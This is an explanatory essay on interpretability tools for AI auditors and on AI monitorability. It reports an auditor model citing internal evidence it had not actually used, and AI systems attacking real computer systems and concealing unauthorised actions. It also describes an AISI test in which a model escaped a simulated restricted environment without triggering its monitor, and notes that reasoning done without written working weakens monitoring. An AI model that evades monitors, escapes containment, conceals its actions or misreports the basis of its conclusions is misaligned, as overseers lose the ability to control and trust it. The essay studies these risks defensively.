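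Poché and colleagues chose the test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A reader who always gave the correct profession would therefore score 50 per cent. But language models that saw only the task and the possible answers, with no explanation and no examples, scored over 70 per cent on several datasets. To do that, they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes:

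$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 70\%$$

The models apparently solved the task themselves and made mistakes in many of the same places as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. Poché and colleagues think the models relied mainly on what they already knew about the task, but say that this doesn't prove they ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where prior knowledge was less useful.

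Hiding the names of the professions doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation can then help a model just by revealing them. A model can't guess that a biography belongs to "Class 0" until it learns what Class 0 is. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted profession, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It beat every real explanation of its type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier reached its predictions.

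Singh and colleagues largely kept GPT-4o from relying on prior knowledge by using invented data with features called $x_0$ and $x_1$. An AI auditor of a medical or legal model won't have that protection. It may report that a model uses smoking to predict lung cancer because smoking causes lung cancer, even if the model ignores smoking. The auditor would be least reliable where a model departs from common knowledge, which is where many serious faults are.

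### Audit reports that cite the wrong evidence

An AI auditor can also reach the right conclusion and support it with irrelevant evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify what the passage required and cite evidence. In some conditions, the evidence included internal data, such as SAE feature labels, from a second language model that had processed the passage. In a control condition, this data came from a different passage, and the auditor didn't know this.

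Five reviewers checked the reports, using accounts of each passage that reviewers had written before seeing any of the reports. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5. High scores are good except in the last column.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
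| Internal data | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal data alone, correctness barely changed, but the reports' claims were much less well tied to the text. Supplying both kinds of evidence made the reports slightly more useful, though it also gave the auditor far more material to draw on. Some increase in misuse of internal data was almost inevitable, because an auditor without that data had almost no way to misuse it.

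The results from the control condition are more worrying. The auditor cited nearly as many pieces of evidence per report when it had internal data from the wrong passage as when it had the right data (9.65 against 10.13). It cited about 96 per cent of the available SAE labels when they came from the wrong passage, compared with 93 per cent when they came from the right one. The reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports high scores for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

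The auditor could produce correct reports from the wrong evidence because the passage contained the answer. In a real audit of a model's internals, there may be no such passage, and irrelevant evidence could lead to a false conclusion. A stronger auditor might also notice that the evidence was wrong. But the experiment shows that an auditor can cite internal evidence without having used it. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed this problem.

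### Whether human studies apply to AI auditors

Overload and anchoring, the suspected causes of harm in the apartment experiments, are human limitations. An AI agent with a calculator can evaluate thousands of coefficients without tiring and run hundreds of tests on its own. The null results in humans are therefore weak evidence that AI auditors wouldn't benefit from readable models.

Singh and colleagues replaced human experiments with tests on a language model, which makes sense if the intended reader is a language model. Their gains don't show that a judge or nurse would benefit from the same models. A developer who cites those gains to support a display for people would be repeating the mistake of assuming that what helps one kind of reader will help another.

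Human studies still matter because someone has to decide what to do with an AI auditor's report. Yoo's reviewers could recognise irrelevant evidence partly because they had independent accounts of each passage to compare with the reports. An official who receives only the report cannot make that comparison, and data scientists in an earlier study accepted a planted fault because a tool displayed it clearly. European law also calls for human oversight of high-risk systems.

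The methods of the user studies carry over to AI auditors better than their results do. The comparison by Alufaisan and colleagues needed a group that saw predictions without explanations, and researchers likewise need to test an AI auditor without its interpretability tool. Scrambled internal data serves as a placebo. Researchers can run hundreds of these audits cheaply, so small samples are much harder to excuse than they were for the four teams in 2025, as long as researchers vary the auditors and the faults.

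### Assessments from December 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's written output doesn't reveal and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

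A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar move, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. Both teams now give priority to results on particular tasks over a complete, readable account of a network, which was the goal that most resembled an inherently interpretable model. Neither team has concluded that a full understanding is impossible.

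One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its activations may contain evidence that its written explanation leaves out. Their aim is to understand the behavior, though a developer still has to show that this understanding leads to a repair.

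The other main reason is monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers commonly use one language model to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. This reasoning is far easier to read than activations, but it is useful only if the monitored model does its important thinking there.

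AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

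AISI also instructed models to try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor reviewed only their actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all of the most complex escapes. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of test runs in which it refused to try. The figures therefore describe what the model could do when told to, and don't show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

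These trends strengthen the case for internal tools. Looking inside tabular models adds less as black-box tests improve, but it may add more for frontier models because visible reasoning, one of the best alternatives, is getting worse as a source of evidence. Lindsey concludes that methods of inspecting activations have become more urgent, while AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

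However, needing a tool isn't evidence that it works. A developer who adds an internal monitor should plant known misbehaviour in test runs and compare what reviewers catch with and without it. The comparison has to include false alarms, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are harmful, and that a monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones but also 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch 90 harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If people have to review all the alarms, the developer also needs to test whether they can pick out the 90 real ones in the time they have.
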